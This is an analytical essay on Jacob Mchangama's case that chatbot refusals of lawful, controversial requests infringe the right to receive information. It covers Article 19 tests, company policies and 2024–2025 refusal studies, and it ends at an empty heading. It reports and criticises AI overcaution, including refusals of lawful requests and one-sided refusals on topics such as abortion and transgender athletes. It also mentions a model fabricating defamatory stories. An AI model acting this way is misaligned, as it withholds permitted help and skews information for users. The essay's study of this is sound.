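# Jacob Mchangama's argument that chatbot refusals restrict users' right to receive information

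## What Mchangama argues and where the argument comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline to help with bomb-making, but they have also declined requests on subjects that people may lawfully debate, such as the Israel-Hamas war, the effects of European colonialism and the place of transgender women in women's sport. Jacob Mchangama, a scholar of free speech, argues that when companies make chatbots refuse lawful but controversial requests under vague rules about harm, they restrict users' freedom to seek and receive information. He wants developers to measure their rules against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations provision that protects freedom of expression and sets the conditions for limiting it.

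Mchangama founded and directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, where he is also a research professor. His earlier work on online speech dealt with social media. In 2023 he, Abby Fanlo and Natalie Alkiviadou assessed the hate speech policies of eight platforms in *Scope Creep*. They concluded that the platforms had gone from tolerating controversial speech to restricting a wide range of it, well beyond what the Covenant supports. He has written most of his work on chatbots with Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a lawyer and senior research fellow at the think tank. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) applied the approach of *Scope Creep* to six chatbots.

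### The right to receive information

Article 19 protects readers and listeners as well as speakers, because it covers the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A government that let anyone print a book but forbade libraries to lend it would interfere with readers' right to receive information, even though the author would still be free to speak. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama note, citing the UN's commentary on the article, that the protection extends to ideas many people find deeply offensive.

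American courts found a similar right in the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (Kazaryan, 2026), a filing for Mchangama's think tank, quotes Justice Brennan's remark in that case about "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, applies the same line of cases to AI outputs, arguing that if Americans are free to encounter ideas regardless of their source, it does not matter that a machine composed the words.

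Courts have not settled the point. The mother of a fourteen-year-old boy sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, for wrongful death. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) reports that the judge did not accept this argument in May 2025. Character.AI invoked its users' right to avoid liability, while Mchangama invokes it as a reason for companies to hold less back. His argument also differs from *Lamont* because it concerns restrictions by a private company, not by the government.

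### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A company can shape what its chatbot will answer in three ways. It publishes a usage policy, which sets out what people may ask the model to produce. After the model's initial, general training, the company puts it through safety tuning, which teaches it which requests to answer, decline or answer in part. Many companies also run separate filters, programs that check a request or an answer and block it if it appears to break the rules. OpenAI offers outside developers a check of this kind, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran their own test requests through it in January 2024.

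The user sees only the result, which is sometimes a flat refusal, such as Gemini's "I'm unable to help you with that". Sometimes the chatbot instead gives the opposite of what the user wanted, for example reasons against a position when the user asked for reasons in favour. *That Violates My Policies*, an October 2025 report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, calls refusals "hard moderation" and these opposite answers "soft moderation".

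It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a published rule led to a particular refusal. None of the eight providers in the 2025 report disclosed the training data or the reinforcement learning in which, according to The Future of Free Speech, critical decisions about "helpful" and "harmful" speech take place. This is a difficulty for both Mchangama and his critics. Mchangama can show that a rule is vague and that a chatbot refused, but usually not that the rule caused the refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama acknowledged that they had examined hate speech rules and that other policies might have played a role in blocking the answers.

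### The argument in five steps

Put together from Mchangama's reports, articles and interviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chatbots, and the search, email and writing tools that companies build on them, increasingly stand between people and information.
2. Freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information and ideas, including offensive ones.
3. A few companies with similar rules provide the main chatbots, so users have little choice.
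4. Those rules are vague and reach lawful content.
5. Refusals under such rules therefore narrow the practical exercise of the right, and companies should adopt a human rights standard.

Mchangama's claim that chatbots mediate people's access to information has become easier to support since he first made it. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, and the number was approaching 700 million by August 2025. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Calvet-Bademunt, in an article listed on The Future of Free Speech's site, cited a survey in which about one in five voters had asked chatbots about elections and politics. Many people also ask chatbots about health. Willison (2026) quotes Chengpeng Mou, OpenAI's head of business finance, as reporting about 2 million messages a week on health insurance and about 600,000 on healthcare from people who live in "hospital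 deserts", half an hour's drive from the nearest hospital. According to Mou, seven in ten messages arrive outside clinic hours.

These numbers are stronger evidence of use than of dependence, since a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate can also read a newspaper. The health figures come closest to showing dependence because they include people with no clinic open or nearby, but questions about insurance are not the controversial requests that worry Mchangama. In *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, an early 2024 essay in Time, he and the computer scientist Jules White acknowledged that much of what ChatGPT and Gemini withheld was still available through search engines and YouTube. They replied that Microsoft and Google were building the same models into search, word processing and email, and they feared a word processor that would stop its user from analysing or even criticising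 a "harmful" topic. They noted that people could, at the time, still override the AI and write what they liked. The premise therefore rests partly on a prediction about what companies will do with these products.

Freedom of expression covers receiving information as well as speaking. This is the least disputed step in the argument because it is in the treaty's text. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt said that heavy restrictions harm the diversity of perspectives available to him even when he is the only person who will see the answer.

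In their 2024 report, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama based the claim that users lacked choice on two observations. All the major chatbots that were free to use on the web had restrictive speech policies, and most newer AI companies depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and distribution. They had found no reliable market shares and inferred that the market was concentrated. Their later work makes this premise look weaker. By October 2025 they were ranking eight providers whose models visibly differed in their willingness to engage, from xAI's Grok 4, the most willing, to Alibaba's Qwen. Three of the eight models were open-weight, meaning that outsiders can obtain the parameters and run the model themselves. A user who meets a refusal can now try another chatbot, although many people may never look beyond the one that comes with their phone or search engine. Mchangama treats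 such alternatives as part of the remedy. In a 2025 Big Think interview, *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, he called for an environment in which open-source models flourish and no company is "a single choke point".

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt gave examples of vague rules in *The Conversation* in April 2024. Google's rules banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred", and the rules for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, banned "content that may spread misinformation". International standards generally protect even false statements unless there is a strong reason to limit them, such as foreign interference in an election, so a ban on whatever "may" mislead covers a lot of lawful speech.

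In their *Time* essay, Mchangama and White describe asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, the American comedian who was convicted of obscenity in the 1960s for his routines and posthumously pardoned in 2003. Both chatbots praised him for pushing the boundaries of free speech but refused to give examples of how he had done it. The case shows how a rule about harm can keep users from getting historical facts, though it is one anecdote about two products in early 2024.

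According to the 2024 report, a company whose own rules are vague also has little to point to when officials informally pressure it to suppress some kind of answer, a practice American lawyers call jawboning.

If the first four premises hold, refusals leave people with less information within easy reach. The final step is to show that companies ought to change their policies, which does not follow from this alone. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that the companies' market power gives their policies an outsize effect on access to information, and that this influence brings responsibility. They propose Article 19's three-part test as the standard. Under it, a restriction must be based on a clear public rule, pursue one of the aims the article lists, and use the least intrusive, proportionate means.

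They also argue that chatbots warrant looser rules than social media, because a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who requested it, while a post spreads to people who never asked for it. They prefer alternatives to refusal for hateful or false content, such as adding context or opposing facts, or letting users adjust the chatbot's settings. They warn that refusals may push some users towards chatbots that specialise in hateful material.

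### How the position developed

The February 2024 report was a snapshot based on the six chatbots' policies as collected on 8 January. It described its evidence from test requests as anecdotal and said that the situation might look very different within a year. It presented the results, including refusals of more than 40 percent of the requests, as a problem for others to research further. The April 2024 article in *The Conversation* discussed market power more. It cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression, as an example of a legal duty that follows from size.

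In April 2025 Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Isabelle Anzabi, a research associate at the think tank, reported in an update titled "One Year Later" that some models had become more open. The report of October 2025 was much broader. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led the project and wrote its main chapter on AI models, as well as the chapters on the European Union and the United States. They wrote one section of the main chapter with Carlos Olea, a doctoral student in computer science. Carlos Affonso Souza wrote on Brazil, Ge Chen on China, Sangeeta Mahapatra on India and Kyung Sin Park on the Republic of Korea. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University wrote a chapter on measurement.

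In 2024 the complaint was that chatbots refused too much. In 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found fewer refusals and mostly criticized policies that were still vague and training that was still opaque. They wrote that the question was whether companies define restrictions clearly and keep them proportionate, not whether restrictions should exist. This more moderate position weakens the argument somewhat. If vague rules now produce few outright refusals, they are mainly a risk to the right to receive information rather than a current restriction on it, since a company could enforce them more strictly at any time without rewriting them.

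From late 2025, Mchangama focused more on governments. *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* begins with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who told Google to shut down its model Gemma after it fabricated defamatory stories about her. Google disabled consumer access the next day. The essay also mentions the Dutch data protection authority, which had warned voters that chatbots gave biased election advice. RealClearBooks listed the same essay in 2025 as *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too*, a headline that goes further than what he has said elsewhere. In *Sexting chatbot ban points to looming battle over AI rules*, he conceded to the news agency AFP that bots may have no free speech rights, but objected to unchecked government power over "even synthetic speech".

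The book that Mchangama published with the lawyer Jeff Kosseff in April 2026 still treats AI as a new area for advance restrictions on content by corporations as well as governments, according to The Future of Free Speech's *New Book Calls for a Global Recommitment to Free Speech* (2026). But the think tank's defence of companies against the state is in tension with its demands on them. In her July 2026 filing, Kazaryan argued that developers exercise protected editorial discretion when they choose training material and set output policies, and that government may not compel a private entity to be balanced. On that view, an American developer may keep its rules as restrictive as it likes, and companies can adopt Mchangama's standard only voluntarily.

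Policymakers and companies do not yet have guidelines to adopt. In October 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues announced that the think tank was developing some. After a meeting of academics, regulators and companies at Örebro University in Sweden that December, The Future of Free Speech (2025) referred to human-rights-based approaches and planned to analyse more countries, but it did not issue guidelines. None appear among the latest AI items it had posted by late October 2026. A developer who wanted to comply would have to infer from the reports' criticisms what rules would be acceptable.

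### The limits he accepts

Mchangama does not claim that companies are breaking the law. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama state that developers have no legal obligation to follow international human rights law in their content policies, that companies have their own freedom of expression, and that they may weigh business considerations. A provider may want to protect its reputation or avoid offending people in the many countries it serves.

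He also accepts many limits on what chatbots should do. The 2024 report lists child exploitation material, bomb-making manuals, plans for school shootings, biohazards, weapons and malware. The *Time* essay adds blueprints for chemical and biological weapons, and nonconsensual sexual images, including fake ones. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's (2024) summary of the report includes existential risks among the harms that "need to be firmly tackled".

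The refusals Mchangama accepts on this list go beyond what the law prohibits. Child abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, but in many countries a person may lawfully publish malware code or technical facts about a pathogen. He accepts refusals in those cases because the possible harm is grave and specific. He objects to refusals based on offence or a vaguely described harm. Any standard he proposes has to let developers separate the acceptable refusals from the objectionable ones when a request falls between a comedian's routine and a weapon design. His argument also applies only to general-purpose chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues consider strict content controls often appropriate for customer service bots and other single-purpose tools, since people do not use them to explore ideas.

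## Whether Article 19 can govern a company's chatbot

Governments wrote the Covenant to restrain governments, so a company that wanted to follow Mchangama's advice would need to know which refusals Article 19 permits and would want a reason to accept the article.

### What the test requires

Article 19(3) allows a restriction on expression only if it meets the requirements of legality, legitimacy and necessity.

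Legality means that people can find and understand the rule. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says the rule must be precise enough for individuals to regulate their conduct by it. Companies do not pass laws, so Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept a public, detailed written policy instead.

The legitimacy requirement allows restrictions only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Sparing people offence and suppressing falsehood for its own sake are not permitted aims.

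To be necessary, a restriction must be the least intrusive way of achieving its aim, and preventing the harm must be worth the loss of speech. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama borrow three steps that the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad suggested for social media. A company first looks for tools that would achieve the aim without interfering with speech. It then picks the least intrusive tool and, finally, shows that the tool works.

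David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, suggested that a company whose rules differ from international standards should give a reasoned explanation in advance. Under this approach, a provider could keep a stricter rule for business reasons if it stated those reasons publicly.

### Incitement and the Rabat factors

The Covenant also requires some restrictions. Under Article 20(2), states must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document published in 2013, offers guidance on reconciling this duty with Article 19. It separates speech that is criminal from speech that may justify a civil or administrative penalty, and both from speech that is merely intolerant or uncivil and should carry no legal sanction. Six factors help to decide whether speech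 is serious enough to be a crime:

1. the social and political context
2. the speaker's status
3. the speaker's intent to incite an audience against a group
4. the content and form of the speech
5. how far it spreads
6. how likely and how imminent the harm is

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that the last two factors favour looser rules for chatbots than for social media, because only the person who asks sees the answer. They assume that safety tuning works well enough to keep hateful text away from users who did not ask for it. They conclude that most limits on hate speech, if society needs them, belong in the systems that publish content.

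This reasoning is convincing when a user only wants to read the answer, but less so when the user wants a text to publish. In the authors' 2024 test, 18 of the 28 requests were for Facebook posts. Facebook's own rules would still apply to such posts, and the authors thought chatbots could answer most or all of their requests without breaking those rules. But this leaves the restricting to social media platforms, which Mchangama had criticised in *Scope Creep* for restricting too much.

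Two of the other four factors, the speaker's status and intent, seem to change for chatbots, though the authors say that none of the four obviously does. A court can find out whether a speaker is a popular preacher or an unknown student, and what he meant to achieve. A chatbot company usually knows neither, and its model gives the preacher and the student the same text. By October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had become more cautious about the comparison. They wrote that it was uncertain how far the international standards should apply to AI, because conversations with chatbots are private and often go back and forth.

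### One rule and two requests

Suppose a user asks Inflection's chatbot Pi for a social media post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in China, a request that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use as an example. In 2024, Pi had a ban on "content that may spread misinformation".

Inflection's rule fails the legality requirement. The company published it but did not define misinformation or name the harm it wanted to prevent, and the word "may" does not specify how likely that harm must be. Experts have disagreed about the origin of the virus, so a user could not predict whether the post would break the rule.

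The company could probably find a legitimate aim after the fact, most obviously public health, or the protection of reputations, which a post accusing a particular laboratory might damage. But Irene Khan, who followed Kaye as special rapporteur, has said that any restriction on disinformation needs a "close and concrete connection" to one of the listed aims. The connection to health is thin here, since a belief about where the virus came from does not determine whether someone should get vaccinated. The Human Rights Committee has also ruled out general bans on incorrect interpretations of past events, and the laboratory theory, if false, is such an interpretation.

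Refusing the request is also the most intrusive option. The chatbot could write the post and tell the user that the origin is in dispute, or set out the main evidence on each side. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues do not expect companies to endorse the theory. They think it reasonable for the chatbot to give the most reliable information or the range of views available if the user only asks whether the virus leaked.

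A narrower rule might satisfy Article 19. A company could prohibit forged laboratory records, or posts that accuse a named scientist, without evidence, of releasing the virus, and give the protection of reputations as its reason.

A request for bomb-making instructions leads to a different result. The company can describe the prohibited content exactly, and the rule clearly aims to protect national security and other people's right to life. Adding context or counterarguments would not make working instructions less dangerous. The necessity requirement still limits the rule to details such as quantities and assembly steps, because a history student can learn how a bomb changed a war without them. The authors' point about limited spread does not help the user here, because a single reader is enough to cause the harm.

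The test is less decisive when a request falls between these two. For example, a user might ask for a post claiming that vaccines spread the virus and urging readers to refuse them. Public health is clearly at stake, so the outcome depends on whether adding a correction would protect readers as well as a refusal would. But the user can leave the correction out when copying the post to Facebook. To justify either refusing or adding a correction, the company would need evidence about how people use such texts, which the legal test cannot provide.

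In a 2026 position paper, *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, Calvet-Bademunt turned the test into checkable criteria for disinformation rules. He meant them for machine learning teams that draft rules and enforcement guidance. Whether a model can learn such a test in training is a separate question. The criteria partly provide the guidelines that the think tank promised in 2025.

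### From states to companies

Arguments for applying human rights standards to companies as well as states usually rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 document that is not a treaty. Human rights protections historically focused on governments, but the Guiding Principles established that businesses also have a responsibility to respect human rights, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law points out (ECNL, 2025). Companies should avoid infringing people's rights, including those in the Covenant, and should address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and Meta have explicitly committed to aligning with international human rights law, so critics can hold these three companies to their own promises.

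Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, applies this framework to generative AI. She argues that the global standard protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI outputs, and to impart those outputs as part of their own speech. Governments that restrict outputs therefore have to meet Article 19's conditions. Companies that provide general-purpose AI services "should also respect" freedom of expression. Her article supports Mchangama's position, but she describes a weaker duty for companies than for states.

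It is also unclear when a company infringes a right by declining to write something. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people usually understand free speech as protection from interference, which does not entitle them to other people's help. He was writing about social media users whose posts attract few readers, but someone who asks a chatbot for a Facebook post is also asking for help, and is no worse off than before if it declines.

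The authors mainly answer that market power brings responsibility. Brown quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who holds that a company must respect freedom of expression while it controls a public forum. Kramer had Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in mind. His argument fits a chatbot less well because its users do not meet or address one another through it.

Mchangama and his co-authors also argue that clear rules would serve companies' own interests by giving them something to cite against pressure from officials. In his essay for the magazine Persuasion, Mchangama describes officials "from Brussels to New Delhi" using regulations, threats and public shaming to influence what people can learn from AI. Khan has likewise argued that grounding usage policies in human rights standards helps companies resist state pressure to remove legitimate speech.

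The Gemma episode that opens the essay only partly supports the argument. Protecting reputation is one of the aims listed in Article 19(3), so a rule modelled on the article would not have helped Google defend the false stories about Senator Blackburn. It might have helped Google defend a narrower fix than withdrawing consumer access to the whole model. The argument would be stronger with a case in which a company cited a precise rule and an official backed down.

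### What companies can answer

An American company can reply that its rules are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, Justice Kagan wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their guidelines to decide what appears in people's feeds. Brown thinks an AI company's decision to keep its chatbot from producing certain text is arguably expressive in the same way. But he adds that under an older Supreme Court test, conduct counts as expression only if an audience would recognise the intended message, and users may see no message in a guardrail that keeps a conversation from becoming too sexual.

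Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt do not need to win this dispute, because they concede that companies have freedom of expression and ask them to adopt the standard voluntarily. A company can still be criticised even if it has a right to disobey government orders. But the concession means that a user's right to receive information gives him no claim that the company must honour.

Mchangama concedes that Article 19 belongs to a treaty that binds only states. When a democratic state restricts speech, a legislature normally writes the rule and an independent court can review it, but an AI company writes its own policy, trains the model to follow it and decides any appeal. Without a court to review the company's decisions, Article 19 becomes a checklist that the company applies to itself, and outsiders can check only what it publishes.

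Another objection is that "public order" and "morals" are broad enough to justify almost any refusal by a nervous company. The authors rely on the other parts of the test to prevent this. They quote the Human Rights Committee's case law, which says Article 19(3) is no "license to prohibit unpopular speech", and they expect a company to connect each restriction to a specific need. This only works if someone requires the company to show that connection, which is again what a court would do.

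The First Amendment would leave companies less room to refuse requests, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge that it protects speech most strongly. They reject it as a benchmark because people use these chatbots worldwide, and it protects speech that would be unlawful in many other democracies. The Covenant is widely accepted, with 173 ratifications by their 2024 count. Giving up some protection for speech in exchange for that acceptance is sensible for a company that wants one set of rules for every market.

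A company that adopts the Covenant's article on expression, however, could hardly ignore its article on privacy. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) uses the same body of law to argue that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping depend on mass invasions of privacy. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues admit that human rights law often requires balancing competing rights. The more rights a company has to balance, the less the standard constrains its choices about speech.

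Finally, a refusal leaves other sources open, including search engines and more permissive chatbots. Anzabi's June 2026 Tech Policy Press article, *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, contains a partial reply. She notes that web searches now often return an AI-generated summary, so search is no longer a fully separate source.

Her reply is more convincing when a chatbot withholds facts than when it refuses to draft text. If a chatbot and the search engine built on it both withhold a fact, many people will never learn it. But if a chatbot refuses to write a Facebook post, the user may already know the arguments and can write the post himself. Most of the refusals in the 2024 test were refusals to draft text, so they made expressing a view less convenient more than they limited users' access to information.

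### Claims against the state and complaints about a company

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the wrongful death suit against Character.AI, shows why it matters whether the state or a company restricts a chatbot. A court that awards damages uses state power, so the company could argue that liability would restrict what its other users may receive. FIRE, an American free speech group where Mchangama is a senior fellow, filed a brief in the case arguing that the First Amendment protects AI as an expressive technology. It warned that without such protection officials could dictate a chatbot's answers instead of pressing companies to change them.

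When a chatbot declines to write a person's post, no public authority has acted, and neither the First Amendment nor the Covenant gives that person a claim against the company. A victory for Character.AI would not have created such a claim, because the listener's right that the company invoked would have protected its freedom to supply the chatbot's words without obliging any company to supply more.

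The case also complicates the argument about limited spread. According to the suit, the harm fell on the person using the chatbot, so the conversation was not safer just because nobody else saw it.

Stanger and Schneier criticise free speech claims like Character.AI's, arguing that machines, unlike humans, have no rights. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) similarly argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models lack intentions, that their outputs are therefore not speech, and that users cannot have a US First Amendment right to receive them as speech.

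Others think that listeners' rights do not depend on the speaker's. Brown cites the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who relies on a 1972 case about a Belgian Marxist whom the US government had refused a visa. The Supreme Court acknowledged that Americans who wanted to hear him had First Amendment interests of their own, but ruled for the government. Marco Bassini's 2025 article *Speech without a Speaker* starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Brown quotes Bassini's view that there is "no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from constitutional coverage".

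These replies answer Stanger and Schneier's point about machines, because the person claiming the right is human. The question is also easier under Article 19 than under the First Amendment, because Article 19 refers to "information and ideas of all kinds" and not only to speech. But Bassini's source protects people from "interference by public authority", and Sunstein's example is a government decision. Both support a listener's claim against the state without strengthening Mchangama's complaint about companies.

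Some refusals may fall between the two. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how ten models handled requests for political criticism (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, 2026). Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Claude would make a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticizing the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The simulated user was in Australia, where such criticism is lawful. The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed legal risks. Mchangama's argument is strongest if a foreign government's restrictions did shape the answers, because the company would then be extending state censorship to people outside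 that state's jurisdiction. The Board wants developers to conduct human rights due diligence, which means looking for such effects and reducing them.

Even as a claim against the state, the right to information can be read as opposing chatbot regulation or supporting it. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Brown imagines two governments. One bans chatbots that give out weapon instructions, dangerous conspiracy theories or encouragement to self-harm. The other bans chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and reflect diverse viewpoints. If the right means that governments should leave information providers alone, both laws infringe it, though the first might still be justified. The philosopher Rubén Marciel, whose work Brown discusses, grounds the right in citizens' interest in being well informed and in having well-informed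 fellow citizens. A government might then have a duty to improve what chatbots tell people, and both laws could be ways to fulfil it.

Mchangama wants companies to honour the right without governments enforcing it, which does not fit either reading neatly. A company's refusal does not violate a right that only bars government interference, but if the right requires someone to make sure that people are well informed, a legislature could order chatbots to answer. The Guiding Principles come closest to his approach, but they also give states a role. A policy brief by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, quotes the passage under which states should ensure that business laws "do not constrain but enable business respect for human rights".

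The case for keeping governments out rests largely on distrust of officials. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* argues that a future illiberal government could misuse vague powers over chatbots' political content, and recommends openness, competition and more user control. Mchangama does accept modest regulation. He told AFP that the safest option for now was to require that people be told whether they are dealing with a human or an AI application.

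## What the studies of policies and refusals found

Besides auditing companies' policies, Mchangama and his co-authors sent chatbots two kinds of lawful but controversial requests in 2024 and 2025. In the first, they said that some people hold a certain view and asked what those people's arguments are. In the second, they asked for a Facebook post promoting the view.

### The 2024 snapshot

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama examined the policies of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, AI21 Labs and Cohere. All six restricted hate speech and misinformation, and none met the legality requirement on either subject. They found that no company's hate speech policy met any of their criteria: naming the protected groups, giving a reason for the restriction, specifying the type of speech and exempting users such as journalists. AI21's rule listed hate speech among "illegal activities" alongside gambling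 and child pornography. Only Cohere defined misinformation. Its definition included "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures", which they feared could help enforce an official narrative.

In January 2024, the researchers gave each chatbot 28 requests once, 10 for arguments and 18 for posts. They did not score Cohere's chatbot, Coral, because it often argued the opposite of what they had asked or reasoned incoherently. The other five fulfilled 59 percent of the requests on average, including 94 percent of those for arguments but only 39 percent of those for posts. Anthropic's Claude 2 had the lowest rate, 36 percent, because it answered every request for arguments but wrote none of the posts. AI21's chatbot fulfilled 93 percent, ChatGPT 71 percent, and Gemini and Pi 46 percent each. Only Gemini refused any requests for arguments.

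Many of the refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post saying that transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's tournaments, but none wrote one saying that they should not. Four chatbots argued against prohibiting abortion, and none argued for it. Gemini, ChatGPT and Pi wrote that COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory and refused to write that it had. AI21's chatbot refused only two posts, the one against transgender women's participation and the one in favour of prohibiting abortion.

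Many people hold the views that the chatbots would not promote. In 2023 American polls that the authors cite, 69 percent of respondents wanted transgender athletes to compete only on teams matching their birth gender, and 35 percent thought abortion should be illegal in most or all cases.

The one-sided refusals support Mchangama's argument better than the averages do. A company can say that it stays out of politics, as Claude 2 did in effect, if its chatbot refuses every campaign post, but not if the chatbot writes for only one side. Each chatbot received each request only once, so a chance refusal could have created a split on one chatbot, but it is unlikely to have created the same split on four.

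The results give less support to the idea that vague rules caused the refusals. All the companies failed the legality requirement, yet their chatbots fulfilled from 36 to 93 percent of the requests. ChatGPT refused eight requests, but OpenAI's tool for checking compliance with its usage policies flagged only one of the 28.

### More answers in 2025

For the October 2025 study, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 prompts to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September. New subjects included Marine Le Pen's exclusion from the French presidential election, the war in Ukraine and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The researchers counted an answer as meeting the request even if it added counterarguments, but as a refusal if it contradicted the request.

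| Model | Arguments prompts met (of 24) | Post prompts met (of 40) | All prompts met | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
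| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

Anthropic and Google roughly doubled their scores. The share of prompts asking for arguments was almost the same in both years, so a change in the mix of requests cannot explain the rise. But the researchers had also changed the prompts themselves and the models they tested. In 2024 they used chatbots that were free on the web. In 2025 they used the default model for paying customers where a company offered subscriptions, and reached it through the interface for software developers. They repeated 12 prompts per model by hand in the ordinary chat window and found no significant difference, which addresses the change of interface but not the difference between free and paid models. Claude went from writing none of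 the requested posts to writing more than half, so the improvement is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

The authors list other limits. They sent each prompt once and in English, ended each conversation after the first answer, and chose the topics by consensus within the team.

The written rules had improved less than the answers. Only Mistral gave a closed list of the groups it protected from hate speech. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek gave some definition of disinformation, but no company with a disinformation rule explained what harm justified all of its restrictions. None clearly stated a legitimate aim under Article 19.

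Even these modest results depend on generous marking, as the authors partly acknowledge. Mistral received credit for its closed list although its terms of service contained another list that ended in "etc." Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received full marks for necessity although their policies did not discuss it, because they had written elsewhere about reducing refusals and testing for a range of viewpoints. One necessity criterion was whether a company had shown that its restriction achieved its goal. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of requests on debated topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model, but this does not show that the remaining refusals prevent any harm.

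### How a company without rules came first

The same study ranked the companies and their models on "free-speech culture", using 27 questions worth up to 66 points. The prompts counted for 16 points and the terms and policies for 16. The remaining points covered explicit commitments to free speech, disclosure about training, openness of the model, transparency towards users, and help for users such as support for many languages. Grok 4 came first with 65 percent of the points, followed by GPT-5 with 60 percent. Claude, Gemini and Llama were close behind. Mistral's model, which had complied with 95 percent of the prompts, came sixth because the company earned no points for its commitments or its disclosure about training.

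xAI had no rule on hate speech or disinformation. It warned users that its service might produce coarse language or violence, and asked them not to mislead people about where outputs came from. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues therefore marked it "not applicable" throughout their policy audit. In the ranking, however, xAI received 11 of the 16 points for terms and policies, the highest score of any company. Anthropic was next with 7. The chapter gives only the total for this part and refers readers to an appendix for the completed questionnaires, so it does not explain how a company with no such rules to assess earned so many points.

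The authors may have treated the absence of a restriction as the best outcome. That would be consistent with Article 19, since the three-part test applies only to restrictions. But the points put Grok 4 first. Without the part on terms and policies, it would have had 32 points and fallen to fourth, behind GPT-5 (35.8), Llama 4 (35.2) and Gemini (34.6).

Giving companies high marks for having no rule also conflicts with the authors' warning that good answers are not enough without a durable framework, because a company's approach can otherwise shift unpredictably. Later results for xAI illustrate the risk. SpeechMap, an open research project that tests how models respond to requests to write contentious speech, scored Grok 4.20 at 98.2 percent when the model reasoned before answering and 62.6 percent when it did not. Because of the lower score, xAI lost first place among AI companies to Mistral.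 In an earlier SpeechMap ranking of 19 companies, Google came seventh, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth. OpenAI and Anthropic rank much lower there than in the think tank's ranking because SpeechMap scores only what the models write, not commitments or language support.

People who worry about hatred also see a model's willingness to write anything differently. Weeks before the think tank ran its prompts, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted on a US senator's website, asked xAI how it kept its models from promoting antisemitic conspiracy theories. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, ranked Grok last for its handling of antisemitic and extremist content. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues left illegal material out of their prompts and chose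 subjects of active public debate, so a perfect score in their test does not show whether a model can recognise incitement.

### Posts that argued the other side

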